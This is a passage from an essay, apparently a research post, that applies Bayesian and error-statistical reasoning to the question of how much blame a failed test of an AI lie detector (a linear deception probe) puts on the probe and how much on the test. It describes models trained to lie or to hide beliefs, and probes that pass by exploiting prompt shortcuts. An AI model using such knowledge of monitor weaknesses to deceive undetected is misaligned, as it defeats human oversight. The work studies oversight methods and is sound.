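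A fourth detector, another language model that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82. It corresponds to the older detector that passes, so its result seems to put the blame on the probes. But the comparison is less clean than in the table, because the researchers had already used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs. The fourth detector might have passed even if, for example, the models' activations carried no trace of the belief when the models answered. If its chance of passing despite such a fault were 50% instead of 10%, h would end at 0.155 instead of 0.041, still below the 0.231 for a probe that fails alone.

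### How broadly to state h

So far h has been a claim about one probe. People who defend a method after a failure often mean a broader claim, and the prior depends on which claim h states. The next table gives three wordings of h, each with an invented prior.

| Wording of h | In the probe example | Before e | After e |
|---|---|---|---|
| This implementation works | This probe has found the model's representation of deception | 0.50 | 0.231 |
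| The method can work | Some linear probe, perhaps with better training data, could find it | 0.70 | 0.538 |
| The underlying idea is right | The model has such a representation, and its activations reveal it | 0.85 | 0.769 |

Each claim in the table implies the one below it, so each prior must be at least as high as the one above it. The method gets 0.70 because the team tried only one of many possible training sets. The underlying idea gets 0.85 because it could be right even if no *linear* probe could read the representation.

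In every row, the failure refutes the same claim, that this probe works and the test was sound, which had a probability of 0.35. To get the last column, we subtract 0.35 from each prior and divide by the remaining 0.65. The broader claims lose less probability because they can be true even if this probe is useless. For them, the quality of the team's training data is in effect an auxiliary assumption rather than part of h. The chance that this probe worked and the test was sound was 0.5 given that the method can work, compared with 0.7 given that this implementation works. A reader who gave the method a prior of 0.55, because she thought a better training set would hardly help, would end with a posterior of 0.308.

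There is good evidence that implementations differ enough for the distinction to matter. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), far more than to the choice of layer. According to *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutral text fail after trivial changes of style, but adding four styles to the training data makes them work on new styles too. One failed probe is therefore weak evidence against probes in general.

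The flat-earther experiment shows more directly that probing can work much better than its earlier implementations did. Every earlier probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested failed at least one of their three tests for shortcuts. They then trained a simple linear probe of their own, adding questions that the prompt orders the model to answer falsely, so that obeying the prompt no longer always meant telling the truth. This probe scored 1.000 on all three tests and 0.976 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

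The new probe's perfect scores are not very surprising, since the researchers designed the training data with those shortcuts in mind. The 0.976 is better evidence. But an earlier probe passed all three tests almost perfectly on another model, Gemma 4, and then scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. There must be other unidentified shortcuts, and the new probe may have learned some of them.

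In Jayabahu's game, probes trained on both kinds of conversation could read the true bit perfectly, even though a truth probe scoring near 0 might suggest that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. These probes also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. Because the prompt states the bit, they may have been reading a stored copy of the prompt. The experiment shows that information about the truth was still there, but not that the model had a belief and contradicted it.

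A broad claim can more easily remain probable after a failed experiment because it implies less. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular lie detector needs the claim in the top row of the table to be true, and a probability of 0.769 for the underlying idea does not justify using that detector.

Claims about a method also differ in how well the method must work for them to be true. Cooney and colleagues separate a "strong hope", that lie detectors can support confident statements about what a model believes, from a "weak hope", that they can be one useful tool among several. Such a confident statement might be that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 on models trained to lie is a clear failure for the strong hope, but not necessarily for the weak one. Under the weak hope, a detector can also be useful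 if it responds to misbehaviour in general and not to lying as such, whereas under the strong hope that shortcut counts as a rival to h. The wording of h therefore also changes which likelihoods belong to h and which to its rivals.

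## Where the probabilities come from, and whether they solve the problem

Applying the formula to a failed probe requires five or six numbers, and nearly all those used for the lie detector so far are invented. Mayo thinks the numbers in the historical examples are no better. She compares Dorling's lunar calculation to a homework problem in which the student already knows which assumption the astronomers blamed and has to find probabilities that give the same result under Bayes' rule.

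Scientists who held Dorling's beliefs with the probabilities of h and a exchanged would keep the assumption about the earth's rotation (a) and give up Newton's theory (h). Bayes' rule gives no reason to prefer either set of probabilities. Mayo therefore argues that the Duhem–Quine problem remains, as the problem of justifying the probabilities.

The objection is sound, but it matters which probabilities one exchanges. The next table starts from Dorling's lunar figures.

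| What is exchanged | h before | a before | h after e | a after e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| Only the priors | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.560 | 0.067 |
| Only the likelihoods | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.560 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.897 |

Laudan (1997), in *How About Bust?*, writes that reversing the initial probabilities would obviously lead to the opposite conclusion. Dorling's own swap of the priors, in the second row, shows that this is wrong for the moon example. In this case, the likelihoods determine which hypothesis is blamed. To exchange them, a critic would have to claim that a disturbance of the earth's rotation could hardly ever produce the observed acceleration, while a false theory of gravity would produce it one time in twenty. Astronomers could debate that claim using physics, rather than relying only on their prior confidence in Newton's theory.

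Mayo also doubts that anyone can estimate one of the likelihoods, the probability of e if h is false, since it depends partly on theories nobody has thought of. It is also odd to ask how probable e was when everyone already knows that e happened. Dorling asks what odds a typical non-Newtonian would have accepted on the size of the moon's acceleration before anyone had discovered it. Mayo replies that she has no idea and doesn't see why the answer should matter to a scientist who knows the result.

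The philosopher John Earman is more sympathetic to Bayesian methods than Mayo, but he agrees with her that they do not solve Duhem's problem. In a passage she quotes, he calls the Bayesian treatment a "highly qualified success" and thinks it represents the problem in an illuminating way. Mayo finds Duhem's own statement clear enough without probabilities. Laudan's mistake suggests that Earman is right that the treatment is illuminating, since without the calculation it is hard to see that swapping the priors leaves the verdict on the moon unchanged.

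### Three replies to the charge of subjectivity

Strevens distinguishes three ways a Bayesian can respond. One is personalism, Dorling's view, which requires only the consistency that Howson and Urbach ask for. Worrall describes the best-known argument for this requirement. Someone who gives both h and its denial a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if h is true, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if h is false. He would then spend $1.20 and get back exactly $1 whether or not h is true. The argument shows that his beliefs are inconsistent, but it doesn't rule out silly priors that add up to 1.

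Another reply is to look for objective priors, which everyone with the same evidence ought to share. Carnap tried to find them by extending logic, so that a body of evidence would support a theory to a definite degree. Worrall uses an example to explain why this failed. An urn holds 50 balls, each either black or white, and ten draws with replacement produce six white balls. If every possible number of white balls is equally likely at the start, the draws raise the probability that exactly half the balls in the urn are white from 0.020 to 0.045. If instead each ball is equally likely to be black or white, that probability rises only from 0.112 to 0.119. Both starting points look like reasonable ways to express ignorance, and Worrall sees no good argument that either is correct.

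The auxiliaries of an alignment experiment raise the same difficulty. A researcher who knows nothing about the lie detector's test might assign a probability of 1/2 to a, since a is either true or false. Or she might assign 1/2 to each of a's four parts, which makes the probability of a only 1/16.

The remaining reply is to look for results that hold whatever the priors are. Hartmann shows, for example, that when scientists have tried hard to find an alternative to a theory and failed, the theory's probability rises for every set of priors that meets a few conditions. The main conditions are that nobody is certain how many alternatives are possible, and that a larger number would make the theory less likely to be true and scientists less likely to miss them all. But the theorem gives only the direction of the change, so the increase could be tiny.

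For a failed experiment, the odds formulas give a more useful result of this kind, because if h and a are independent, the factor by which e multiplies the odds on h does not depend on the prior of h. With the lie detector's starting values from the previous section, an enthusiast who begins at 0.9 ends at 0.73, and a sceptic who begins at 0.2 ends at 0.07. They still disagree about the probe, but they agree that the failure multiplied the odds on h by 0.3. Anyone reporting a failed test could give this factor and let readers apply it to their own priors.

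This deals with only one of the inputs. The two still need to agree on P(a) and the likelihoods, and none of the three replies gives them a way to do so.

### Mayo's alternative

Mayo's own approach, error statistics, uses probability to describe how reliably a test would catch a mistake, and does not assign probabilities to hypotheses. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, Mayo (1997) says that a hypothesis passes a severe test when the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Scientists can blame an auxiliary a for a failure only if the denial of a has passed a severe test. They can blame the hypothesis h only after ruling out a fault in the auxiliary, which requires that the auxiliary itself has passed a severe test. If neither condition holds, they should suspend judgement.

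Mayo takes Dorling's prior of 0.6 for a to mean that the evidence for it was lukewarm. In that case a had not passed a severe test, and she agrees with Dorling that astronomers had no grounds for blaming Newton's theory. But his calculation also lowers the probability of a to 0.003, which makes it practically certain that something was disturbing the earth's rotation. Mayo objects that the moon's acceleration alone left astronomers without adequate grounds for trusting a, but gave them no positive grounds for thinking it false. On her account, they could blame the earth's rotation only once they had evidence of the slowing itself, which became conclusive in 1939.

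Whether 0.003 was too low depends on how well astronomers knew the rivals to Newton's theory. If they had overlooked a theory of gravity that explained the acceleration, Dorling's 1/50 and 0.003 were both too low. Mayo's rule protects against such an oversight, but someone who suspends judgement for eighty years still has to decide which explanation to investigate in the meantime, and a probability helps with that.

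Mayo's main illustration is the 1919 eclipse, when astronomers measured how far the sun bends starlight. They found about the amount that Einstein's theory predicted, twice the Newtonian figure. Newton's defenders proposed several other causes. One was that the moon's shadow cools the air, which then bends the light like a lens. Critics showed that this explanation required much more cooling than anyone observed, and that a realistic amount would have had a negligible effect. They could reject the explanation without deciding how probable Newton's theory was.

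One set of photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, agreed with the Newtonian figure. Arthur Eddington blamed a mirror that the sun's heat had distorted. Newtonians were suspicious because he strongly believed in Einstein's theory, but his argument did not depend on that belief. The observers had noted a serious change of focus at the time. They needed to know that change to within 0.03 mm to estimate the bending from the photographs, but they did not know it that precisely. Newton's defenders had good reason to look for a mistake in this argument and could not find one.

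Mayo uses these cases to answer Duhem's comparison of the physicist to a doctor. A doctor cannot take the patient apart but can test for a throat infection without first listing every other possible cause of the fever and assigning each a probability.

Laudan doubts that error statistics escapes the problem of unknown alternatives. To know that a test of h is severe, one must know how likely h would be to pass if it were false, and "h is false" again covers every rival. He credits Earman with this criticism. Mayo answers that scientists severely test narrower claims. The eclipse observations severely tested the claim that light bends by about the amount Einstein predicted, but not his whole theory, since other theories predicted the same bending. Laudan replies that she has changed the subject, because Duhem's problem was about large theories.

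He seems right about large theories. But most of the auxiliaries in an alignment experiment are narrow claims, such as "these labels are correct" or "the code computes the score properly", and researchers can give a fairly complete list of the ways such claims might be false. Mayo's method is therefore strongest for the auxiliary a. It is weaker for a claim like "this probe has found the model's representation of deception", because the probe may be relying on a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

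### Using the same tests in Bayes' rule

A Bayesian can use a severe test of a as evidence about a. If c is the result that the check comes out well,

odds on a after c = [P(c | a) / P(c | not-a)] × odds on a before c

Mayo's severity corresponds to a small P(c | not-a), meaning that the check would probably have gone badly if a were false. If a sound test passes the check 90% of the time and a faulty one passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds on a by 9. If nearly every faulty test would also pass, a pass leaves the odds almost unchanged.

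The approaches still differ over what may count against the auxiliary assumption a. In the Bayesian calculation, confidence in the hypothesis h counts against a when the experiment fails. Suppose a team is 95% sure that its lie detector works (h) and 70% sure that its test is sound (a), and that the detector would pass if both were true and certainly fail otherwise. When the detector fails, the team should lower its probability for a from 0.7 to 0.10, even though nobody has checked the labels. Mayo would not accept this as a case against the labels. It seems best to treat the 0.10 as a good reason to examine the test, and to wait for the results before telling anyone else that the test was at fault.

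### How probable is a sound test?

To estimate P(a), a team can list the auxiliaries and ask how often assumptions of each kind turn out to be false. For the lie detector, the team could add four more to the earlier four (labels, layer, training and test items): the team read the activations at the right words, the prompts had the same format in training and testing, the scoring code has no errors, and the answers and activations came from the same version of the model. If all eight are independent and each has a probability of 0.9, P(a) is 0.9^8, or about 0.43, so at least one is more likely than not to be false, even though the team is 90% confident in each.

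The value of P(a) depends on the assumption that the faults are independent. It would be 0.9 if the eight faults always occurred together and 0.2 if no two ever did. In practice faults probably cluster, because a careless team makes several. If half of all teams get each step right 99% of the time and the other half 81% of the time, the average for each step is still 0.9, but the chance that all eight are right is 0.55. A reader who knows which kind of team ran the test should use 0.92 for the more careful kind or 0.19 for the less careful kind.

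The figure of 0.9 is a guess, which published base rates can partly replace. One auxiliary assumption is that the test items involve deception. Cooney and colleagues found that most of seven families of model organisms showed little sign of the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so a team that borrows such a model without checking it might give this assumption a probability of about 0.4. P(a) then falls from 0.43 to 0.19. If h has a prior of 0.5 and the probe must fail unless h and a are both true, the failure would lower the probability of h only to 0.45.

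Mayo's distinction also applies to this base rate. Finding little evidence of a belief does not show that the belief is absent, so 0.4 could be too low. The seven families are also a small, non-random sample.

Other findings show where faults are likely without giving a rate. Because the design of the system prompt strongly affects deception probes, a team that tried only one prompt has reason to doubt that its training was adequate. To turn this doubt into a number, the team could run a method known to work with ten reasonable prompts and count how often it misses its target. If it misses three times, 0.7 is a better estimate than 0.9 for that auxiliary, and with the other seven still at 0.9, P(a) falls to 0.33.

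Reproducibility rates need more care, since a second team may fail to get the first team's result because it made a mistake or because the original claim was false. Only the mistakes bear on a. If a third of attempts failed in some field, and half of those failures came from errors in the repeat (both figures are invented), the rate of faulty tests would be one in six rather than one in three.

### Controls, baselines and planted properties

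A positive control is a case where the method should succeed if the equipment is working. For the lie detector, the team could use the same code, prompts and procedure to train a probe for something easy, such as whether an answer is about history or medicine. If this probe also scores 50%, something is wrong with the procedure.

The control checks only some of the auxiliaries. It would probably reveal a fault in the training procedure, the choice of words, the prompt format, the scoring code or the model version. It can't show that the answers' honesty labels are correct, that the layer represents deception, or that the items involve any deception.

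Suppose the control succeeds 90% of the time if those five auxiliaries are all true, because the distinction is easy, and 10% of the time if any is false, because an easy task might still succeed despite a small fault. If each auxiliary has a prior probability of 0.9, the five have a joint probability of 0.59, which rises to 0.93 when the control succeeds. The three unchecked auxiliaries still have a joint probability of 0.73, so P(a) becomes 0.93 × 0.73, or 0.68. The next table shows how this changes the verdict on the lie detector, using a prior of 0.5 for h and again assuming that the probe must fail unless h and a are both true.

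| Before the lie detector fails | P(a) | h after e | a after e |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team runs no control | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| The control passes | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| The control passes, and further checks raise the other three auxiliaries to 0.98 each | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| The control fails | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

Passing the control shifts blame from a to h. Without a control, the team could fairly say that the test was more likely than not to be faulty. After a pass, the probability of a faulty test is close to one half, and after the further checks, most of the blame falls on h. If the control fails, the lie detector's failure is almost no evidence against h.

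These results depend on how demanding the control is. If history and medicine are so easy to tell apart that the control would pass 60% of the time even with a fault present, P(a) rises only to 0.50 and P(h) ends at 0.33, not much lower than with no control.

Mayo also describes the reverse procedure, in which scientists deliberately introduce the suspected fault and see whether it can produce the failure. If the defenders blame wrong labels, the team can take a working probe, corrupt the labels to the extent the defenders suspect, and run the test again. If the score dropped only from 90% to 85%, bad labels of that kind could not explain a score of 50%. This result would lower P(e | h without a) in the formula, and so lower the posterior of h.

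A strong baseline is the best simple method already available, which the team tunes as carefully as its own and runs on the same data. If the baseline succeeds, there was something in the data to detect, and faults that would affect both methods become less likely. The baseline's success cannot reveal a fault that affects only the new method, such as poor tuning, so a team that tries fifty settings for the baseline and five for its own method learns little from losing the comparison. If the prediction was that the new method would do *better* than a very good baseline, the prediction could easily fail even if h and a were both true. That failure would be weaker evidence that the new method does not work, though it might still be a good reason not to use it.

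Researchers can also train a test model to have a known property, and then see whether the method finds it. One example is the model that believes its user is a woman and denies knowing her gender. This is the most direct way to check that there is a lie to detect, but only if the training worked. The seven families of models were also meant to have properties trained into them. So the team needs evidence of the property that is independent of the method under test, such as the model's written reasoning. A model trained this way may also differ from an ordinary one, so a probe could find a crude lie that researchers trained into a model and still miss lies that arise without deliberate training.

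### Interest and hindsight

The people who developed a method usually give h a higher prior than its critics do, and they may have careers or money at stake. One of Mayo's examples is the physicist Oliver Lodge, who believed that the dead communicate through the Newtonian ether and that he could not speak to his dead son Raymond without it. Mayo argues that Lodge may well have had beliefs that, on the Bayesian account, would justify near certainty that something other than gravity had bent the starlight in 1919, but no one at the time treated the strength of his conviction as evidence.

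Lodge is a good example against personal priors, but Mayo may concede too much to him about the likelihoods. By 1919 Newton's theory had a rival that predicted the result almost exactly, so it was no longer protected as it had been in the lunar case. To restore that protection, Lodge would also have had to give Einstein's theory hardly any probability compared with the other rivals. Personalism allows this, but he would have had to say so openly, and other physicists could then have asked him why.

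Interest affects the choice of P(a) less visibly. Gershman notes that psychologists usually regard resistance to contrary evidence as a flaw in reasoning, although Bayes' rule can justify some of it. The rule cannot justify counting the same failure twice. Suppose that before running a test, a team gave a probability of 0.9 to a, the assumption that the test was sound, and 0.5 to h. After the failure, the probability of h should fall to 0.09. But the failure makes the team suspicious of the test, and somebody suggests that 0.5 would have been a fairer prior for a, which would leave h at 0.33. The team would then be using the failure once to lower P(a) and again in the formula, as if 0.5 had been its original estimate.

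If the team finds an actual fault after the failure, it should take that fault into account. But people look harder for faults when they dislike a result. Mayo gives the example of a researcher who expects a substance to cause lung cancer, finds no excess of cases, and searches the data until he discovers that the exposed group took more vitamins. If each comparison has a 1% chance of producing a false alarm, twenty independent comparisons have an 18% chance of producing at least one. In Bayesian terms, finding a possible fault is weak evidence against a if the team would probably have found one in a successful experiment too.

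A simple remedy is for the team to record its probabilities before it sees the result. This also answers part of Mayo's complaint, because the team no longer has to imagine what it would have expected. It does not help with results that everyone already knows, such as the moon's acceleration.

Besides P(h) and P(a), the team should record how likely the method would be to fail under each of the four combinations of h and a, because swapping the likelihoods alone reversed the verdict on Newton. It should also record which controls it will run and what will count as passing them. Critics can record their own values at the same time. If they and the developers give similar likelihoods and differ only about h, they have agreed in advance on how much a failure will count against h. If they differ about a, they know which control to run first.

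Recording priors does not make them reasonable. A developer who is too fond of a method can still write down 0.95 for it. But over many experiments, other people can compare the recorded priors with what happened. If auxiliaries that a laboratory rated at 0.9 turn out to be false three times in ten, its next estimate should be nearer 0.7.

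## What repeated and conflicting results add

After one failed test, a team with priors of 0.5 for h and 0.7 for a should lower its probability for h, the hypothesis that its lie detector works, to 0.231. If the detector then fails tests by two more teams, how much further the probability of h should fall depends on whether a single fault could explain all three results.

### Separate faults and shared faults

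Assume, as before, that the detector passes if h is true and the test is sound, and fails otherwise. Three failures are then certain if h is false, but if h is true they require all three tests to be faulty. When the teams use their own labels, code and test items, and the tests' faults are independent, the chance of three faulty tests is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027. The prior odds on h are 1, so the posterior odds are 0.3 after one failure, 0.09 after two and 0.027 after three, which correspond to probabilities of 0.231, 0.083 and 0.026.

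As repeated failures make h less probable, the auxiliaries become more probable again. The first team's test can have been sound only if h is false, and if h is false, the failures are no evidence against the test's soundness. After each failure, the probability that the test was sound is therefore 0.7 times the probability that h is false. It drops from 0.7 to 0.538 after the first failure, then rises to 0.642 after the second and 0.682 after the third.

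Now suppose all three teams use the same labels, code and test items, so there is only one auxiliary. If h is true, the first failure shows that this auxiliary is false, so the later tests must fail too. They must also fail if h is false. The chance of three failures given h is therefore 0.3, the same as the chance of one, and the probability of h stays at 0.231 however many teams repeat the test.

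Most real cases lie in between. Teams often test a method on different datasets but with the same model or codebase. Let s be the claim that the shared part is sound, and t the claim that one team's own dataset is sound. If h is true, n tests can all fail because the shared part is faulty or because every dataset is:

P(n failures | h) = P(not-s) + P(s) × P(not-t)^n

Suppose P(s) is 0.85, since several teams have used the code without complaint, and P(t) is about 0.82, which keeps the probability of a sound test at 0.7.

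| Failures | h, nothing shared | h, shared code but separate datasets | h, everything shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.150 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.134 | 0.231 |
| Very many | close to 0 | 0.130 | 0.231 |

In the middle column, the probability of h cannot fall below 0.130, because there is a 15% prior chance that a fault in the shared code ruined every result. With P(s) at 0.95, the limit would be 0.048. After three failures, a fourth dataset would lower the probability of h only from 0.134 to 0.131, but proving the shared code sound would lower it to 0.005. Anyone counting the negative results on sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few concept-like units) should first check how many assumptions those results share.

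Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, measures how independent two sources are with a single number, λ, which runs from 0 for a single source to 1 for full independence. On this measure, the chance that both tests here are faulty is 0.3 − 0.21λ, and the shared codebase corresponds to a λ of about 0.59. An earlier measure by the philosopher François Claveau gave some combinations of faults a negative probability.

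People who add up failed replications easily overlook that the attempts may share a fault. In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) imagine someone who admires a researcher and gives odds of 50 to 1 that the researcher's finding is true. Ten other teams fail to reproduce it. Each failure multiplies the odds by a factor between 0.5 and 0.8, and the admirer ends at odds of 0.54 to 1, thinking the finding nearly twice as likely to be false as true. Multiplying the factors assumes that the ten failures are independent. If there were a 10% chance of a common fault that would make every attempt fail even though the finding was true, the odds could never fall below 5 to 1.

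### Adding up the explanations correctly

The philosopher Elie Zahar argued that a long run of failures is evidence against h because its defenders have to suppose that every auxiliary was false. If n independent auxiliaries each have a probability of 1/2, the probability that all of them are false is (1/2)^n. Søberg (2002), in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and experimental economics*, objects that h being false and every auxiliary true is just as improbable. That is correct, but h can be false with any mixture of true and false auxiliaries, and all those mixtures count against h.

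The mixtures also matter for Søberg's own conclusion that repeating an experiment may only strengthen the case for blaming the auxiliaries. He assumes that a failure is most likely under "h without a", less likely under "a without h", and least likely under "neither". Suppose the likelihood falls by a factor of 1.5 at each step. After ten failures, "h is true and every auxiliary false" is 58 times as probable as "h is false and every auxiliary true". But the odds on h have fallen to about a third of their initial value, because the mixtures together outweigh both of these. With independent auxiliaries, a run of similar failures raises the probability of h only if one such failure would have raised it, as a sufficiently near miss would.

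### Why the new probabilities cannot go back into the short formula

After the first failure, h has a probability of 0.231 and a has 0.538. A second failure with the same labels and code leaves h at 0.231. Treating the updated probabilities as new priors and applying the short formula again, which multiplies the odds on h by P(not-a), wrongly lowers h to 0.122, from odds of 0.3 × 0.462, or about 0.138.

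The short formula no longer applies because it requires h and a to be independent, and the first failure made them dependent. If h is true, a is now certainly false, while if h is false, a still has its original probability of 0.7. The correct multiplier is P(not-a | h), which is now 1.

A second test whose auxiliary is entirely new causes no such trouble. The first failure was no evidence about the second team's labels, so their soundness is still independent of h and the multiplier is 0.3. With the shared codebase and separate datasets, it is 0.59. In general, each new result e₂ multiplies the odds on h by

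P(e₂ | h and the earlier results) / P(e₂ | not-h and the earlier results)

If that is hard to work out, one can go back to the original priors and treat all the results as a single piece of evidence, as Dorling does when two experiments conflict.

### Holt, Clauser and quantum theory

Holt's experiment, described above, failed to find the correlations that quantum theory predicts. On Dorling's figures, this result multiplied the odds on quantum theory by 0.2, lowering its probability from 0.45 to 0.14. It also multiplied the odds that Holt's apparatus could detect the correlations by 0.55, lowering that probability from 0.80 to 0.69. Dorling suggests that Holt did not publish because, although he had the result he expected, there was now a 31% chance that his apparatus could not have detected the correlations.

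John Clauser then ran a similar experiment with different equipment and found the correlations. Dorling gives this apparatus a prior probability of only 0.5 of being reliable, because it was less tried than Holt's. Dorling also supposes that the data were preliminary, with a 1% chance that the correlations were a fluke. If quantum theory is true, the probability of the result is 1 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.505. If it is false, only a fluke could produce the result, so the probability is 0.01. The result therefore multiplies the odds on quantum theory by 50.5, which raises its probability from 0.14 to 0.89.

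| | Before either result | After Holt's | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum theory | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.89 |
| Holt's apparatus | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Clauser's apparatus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The probability that Holt's apparatus worked falls from 69% to 8.6% after an experiment that did not use it. (Dorling puts the final figure at about 7%, but his inputs give 8.6%.) After Holt's result, quantum theory could be true only if his apparatus had failed, so later evidence for the theory was evidence against the apparatus. Treating the two as still independent would have left the probability at 69%.

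On these assumptions, physicists trusted Clauser's equipment less than Holt's and hoped for the opposite answer, yet Clauser's result outweighed Holt's because many ordinary faults can hide a correlation but hardly any can create the one that quantum theory predicts. If a faulty apparatus had a 30% chance of producing such a correlation by itself, the probability of quantum theory would have ended at only 0.41. Dorling says he chose the physicists' hopes and expectations to make the case as paradoxical as possible, though he suspected they were close to the truth. He also reports that Clauser ran Holt's apparatus, found nothing wrong with it, and got Holt's result again. This made a careless slip by Holt less likely, but a hidden fault in the design would have affected Clauser too.

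The same asymmetry settled the conflict at Sobral in 1919, where a second telescope's results had agreed with Einstein's prediction. Dorling argues that the only question was which instrument could credibly have been at fault. The distorted mirror that Eddington blamed could have moved the star images from the positions Einstein's theory predicted towards those Newton's predicted, but nobody could think of a similar effect that would have moved the other telescope's images the opposite way.

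### One success and one failure for the same method

In Clauser's case, a success outweighed a failure because a fault in his apparatus could hardly have mimicked quantum correlations. A success does not always outweigh a failure, since a useless lie detector can pass a test by using a shortcut.

Suppose one team reports that the detector failed and another that it passed. Let h be the hypothesis that the detector is sound, with a prior of 0.5, and let each team's test be independently sound with probability 0.7. The first team's test has no shortcuts, so the failure lowers the odds on h from 1 to 0.3. In the second team's test, a sound detector passes if the test is sound, and in every other case the detector gets an undeserved pass with probability f. The pass therefore multiplies the odds on h by (0.7 + 0.3f) / f.

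| f | When it would be reasonable | h after both results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | The second team had excluded every shortcut it could think of, and used many test items | 0.91 |
| 0.23 | Some shortcuts remain, but they work unreliably | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | The lies and the honest answers come from different prompts | 0.26 |

The bottom row resembles the easier test that von Klinski and colleagues examined, in which a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. In that row, the success does little to restore the confidence lost after the failure. Someone comparing the studies therefore has to consider how easily a bad method could have passed one and how easily a good method could have failed the other, rather than just count one study for and one against.

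If both teams used the same model and code and differed only in the topics of their questions, a deserved pass by the second team also shows that the model and code were good enough. The first team's failure is then probably related to its topics, or to a detector that works on only some topics.

### Is varied evidence always better?

The calculations so far favour varied tests over repetitions. Philosophers call the general claim the variety-of-evidence thesis, which holds that, other things being equal, results from independent sources support a hypothesis more than the same results from one source.

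Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found exceptions. In their model, a reliable instrument always reports the truth, while an unreliable one reports "yes" at random with a probability g, whatever the truth is. Let ρ be the probability that an instrument is reliable. Two positive reports from separate instruments then support the hypothesis more than two from the same instrument only if

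(1 − g) × (1 − ρ) < 1/2

Suppose an instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable (ρ), an unreliable one has a 0.1 chance of giving a positive report whether or not the hypothesis is true (g), and the hypothesis has a prior of 0.5. Two positive reports raise the hypothesis's probability to 0.96 if they come from one instrument, but only to 0.92 if they come from two. An instrument that reports at random would seldom give two positive reports, so getting two from the same instrument is good evidence that it is reliable.

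The exception is narrow because the left-hand side can exceed 1/2 only if both factors do. The instrument must be more likely unreliable than reliable, *and* it must give a "yes" less than half the time when it is unreliable. By symmetry, the same condition applies to failures if g is the chance that a faulty test reports a failure. For the lie detector, ρ is 0.7 and g is 1, since a faulty test always makes the detector fail. The left-hand side is therefore 0, so varied tests are better.

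Many software faults are systematic, because the same bug gives the same wrong answer every time. Claveau's (2013) *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* shows that the thesis holds again if unreliable sources are systematically biased instead of random. His comparison of fully independent with fully dependent sources fits a shared codebase better than the model of a random instrument does.

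A biased source may still respond to the truth, however. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, consider sources of this kind that lean towards a positive answer, such as drug trials paid for by the manufacturer, alongside sources that make occasional random errors. Whether it is better to repeat one source or use separate ones depends on the false-positive rate divided by the true-positive rate. If this ratio is lower for the biased source, two positive results from one source count for more than two from separate sources.

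That exception can be tiny. Suppose, using invented rates, that an unbiased study detects 80% of real effects and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, while a biased one detects every real effect and gives a false alarm 6% of the time. If each kind is equally common, two successes multiply the odds by about 269 when they share a source and 268 when they do not. If the biased study gives false alarms 20% of the time, which seems a more natural way to model bias, two successes multiply the odds by about 39 when they share a source and 52 when they do not. The ordinary advice to vary the model, the data and the code is therefore sound for most alignment tests.

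### Results that stay in the drawer

All of this assumes that readers see every result, which they usually don't. Earp and Trafimow cite an anonymous survey in which 67% of psychologists admitted to selectively reporting the studies that "worked". Søberg mentions a similar worry about experimental economics. According to Dorling, Holt's result also went unpublished.

Unpublished failures make the published successes look like stronger evidence than they are, so readers give h too high a prior when a failure is published. Suppose a method has a 0.7 chance of passing a test if h is true and 0.2 if h is false. A reader who sees one success and assumes it was the only attempt multiplies the odds on h by 3.5. But if ten teams had tried, and the reader knew only that at least one had succeeded, the correct factor would be about 1.12, because at least one of the ten would probably pass even if h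 were false. Now another team, which had promised to publish whatever happened, reports a failure. If both readers started with a probability of 0.5 for h, the first ends at 0.57, while one who allowed for unpublished failures ends at 0.30.

Selection can work the other way once a method is famous and its failures are newsworthy. If ten teams independently test a good method, and each has a 30% chance of a faulty test, the probability that at least one team sees a failure is 0.97. Learning only that some team saw a failure would then be almost no evidence against h. But if journals accept a failure only when the team has run thorough controls, P(a) is higher for a published failure than for an unpublished one, and h should take more of the blame.

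Even an obvious failure may be weak evidence. Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, reanalysed 72 psychology studies and their replications, allowing for publication bias in the originals. No replication gave strong evidence that the effect was absent.

Mayo (2025) argues that Bayes factors, the likelihood ratios that some statisticians recommend in place of significance tests, are insensitive to this kind of selection because they depend only on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. A Bayesian can reply that the evidence includes both the data and the fact that they reached the reader, as in the calculation with ten teams. This reply is correct in principle, but it requires an estimate of the number of unreported attempts, which none of the published papers include.

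## When replacing an auxiliary is reasonable

When developers defend a method that has failed, they usually name a particular fault in the test. They rescue h by replacing the auxiliary a with another assumption, a′, that fits the result. In Strevens's formulation, h and a together imply that e will not occur, h and a′ together imply that it will, and a and a′ cannot both be true. So far, the only alternative to a has been that the test was faulty somewhere. Accepting a rescue also requires believing in one specific fault.

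### Glorious and desperate rescues

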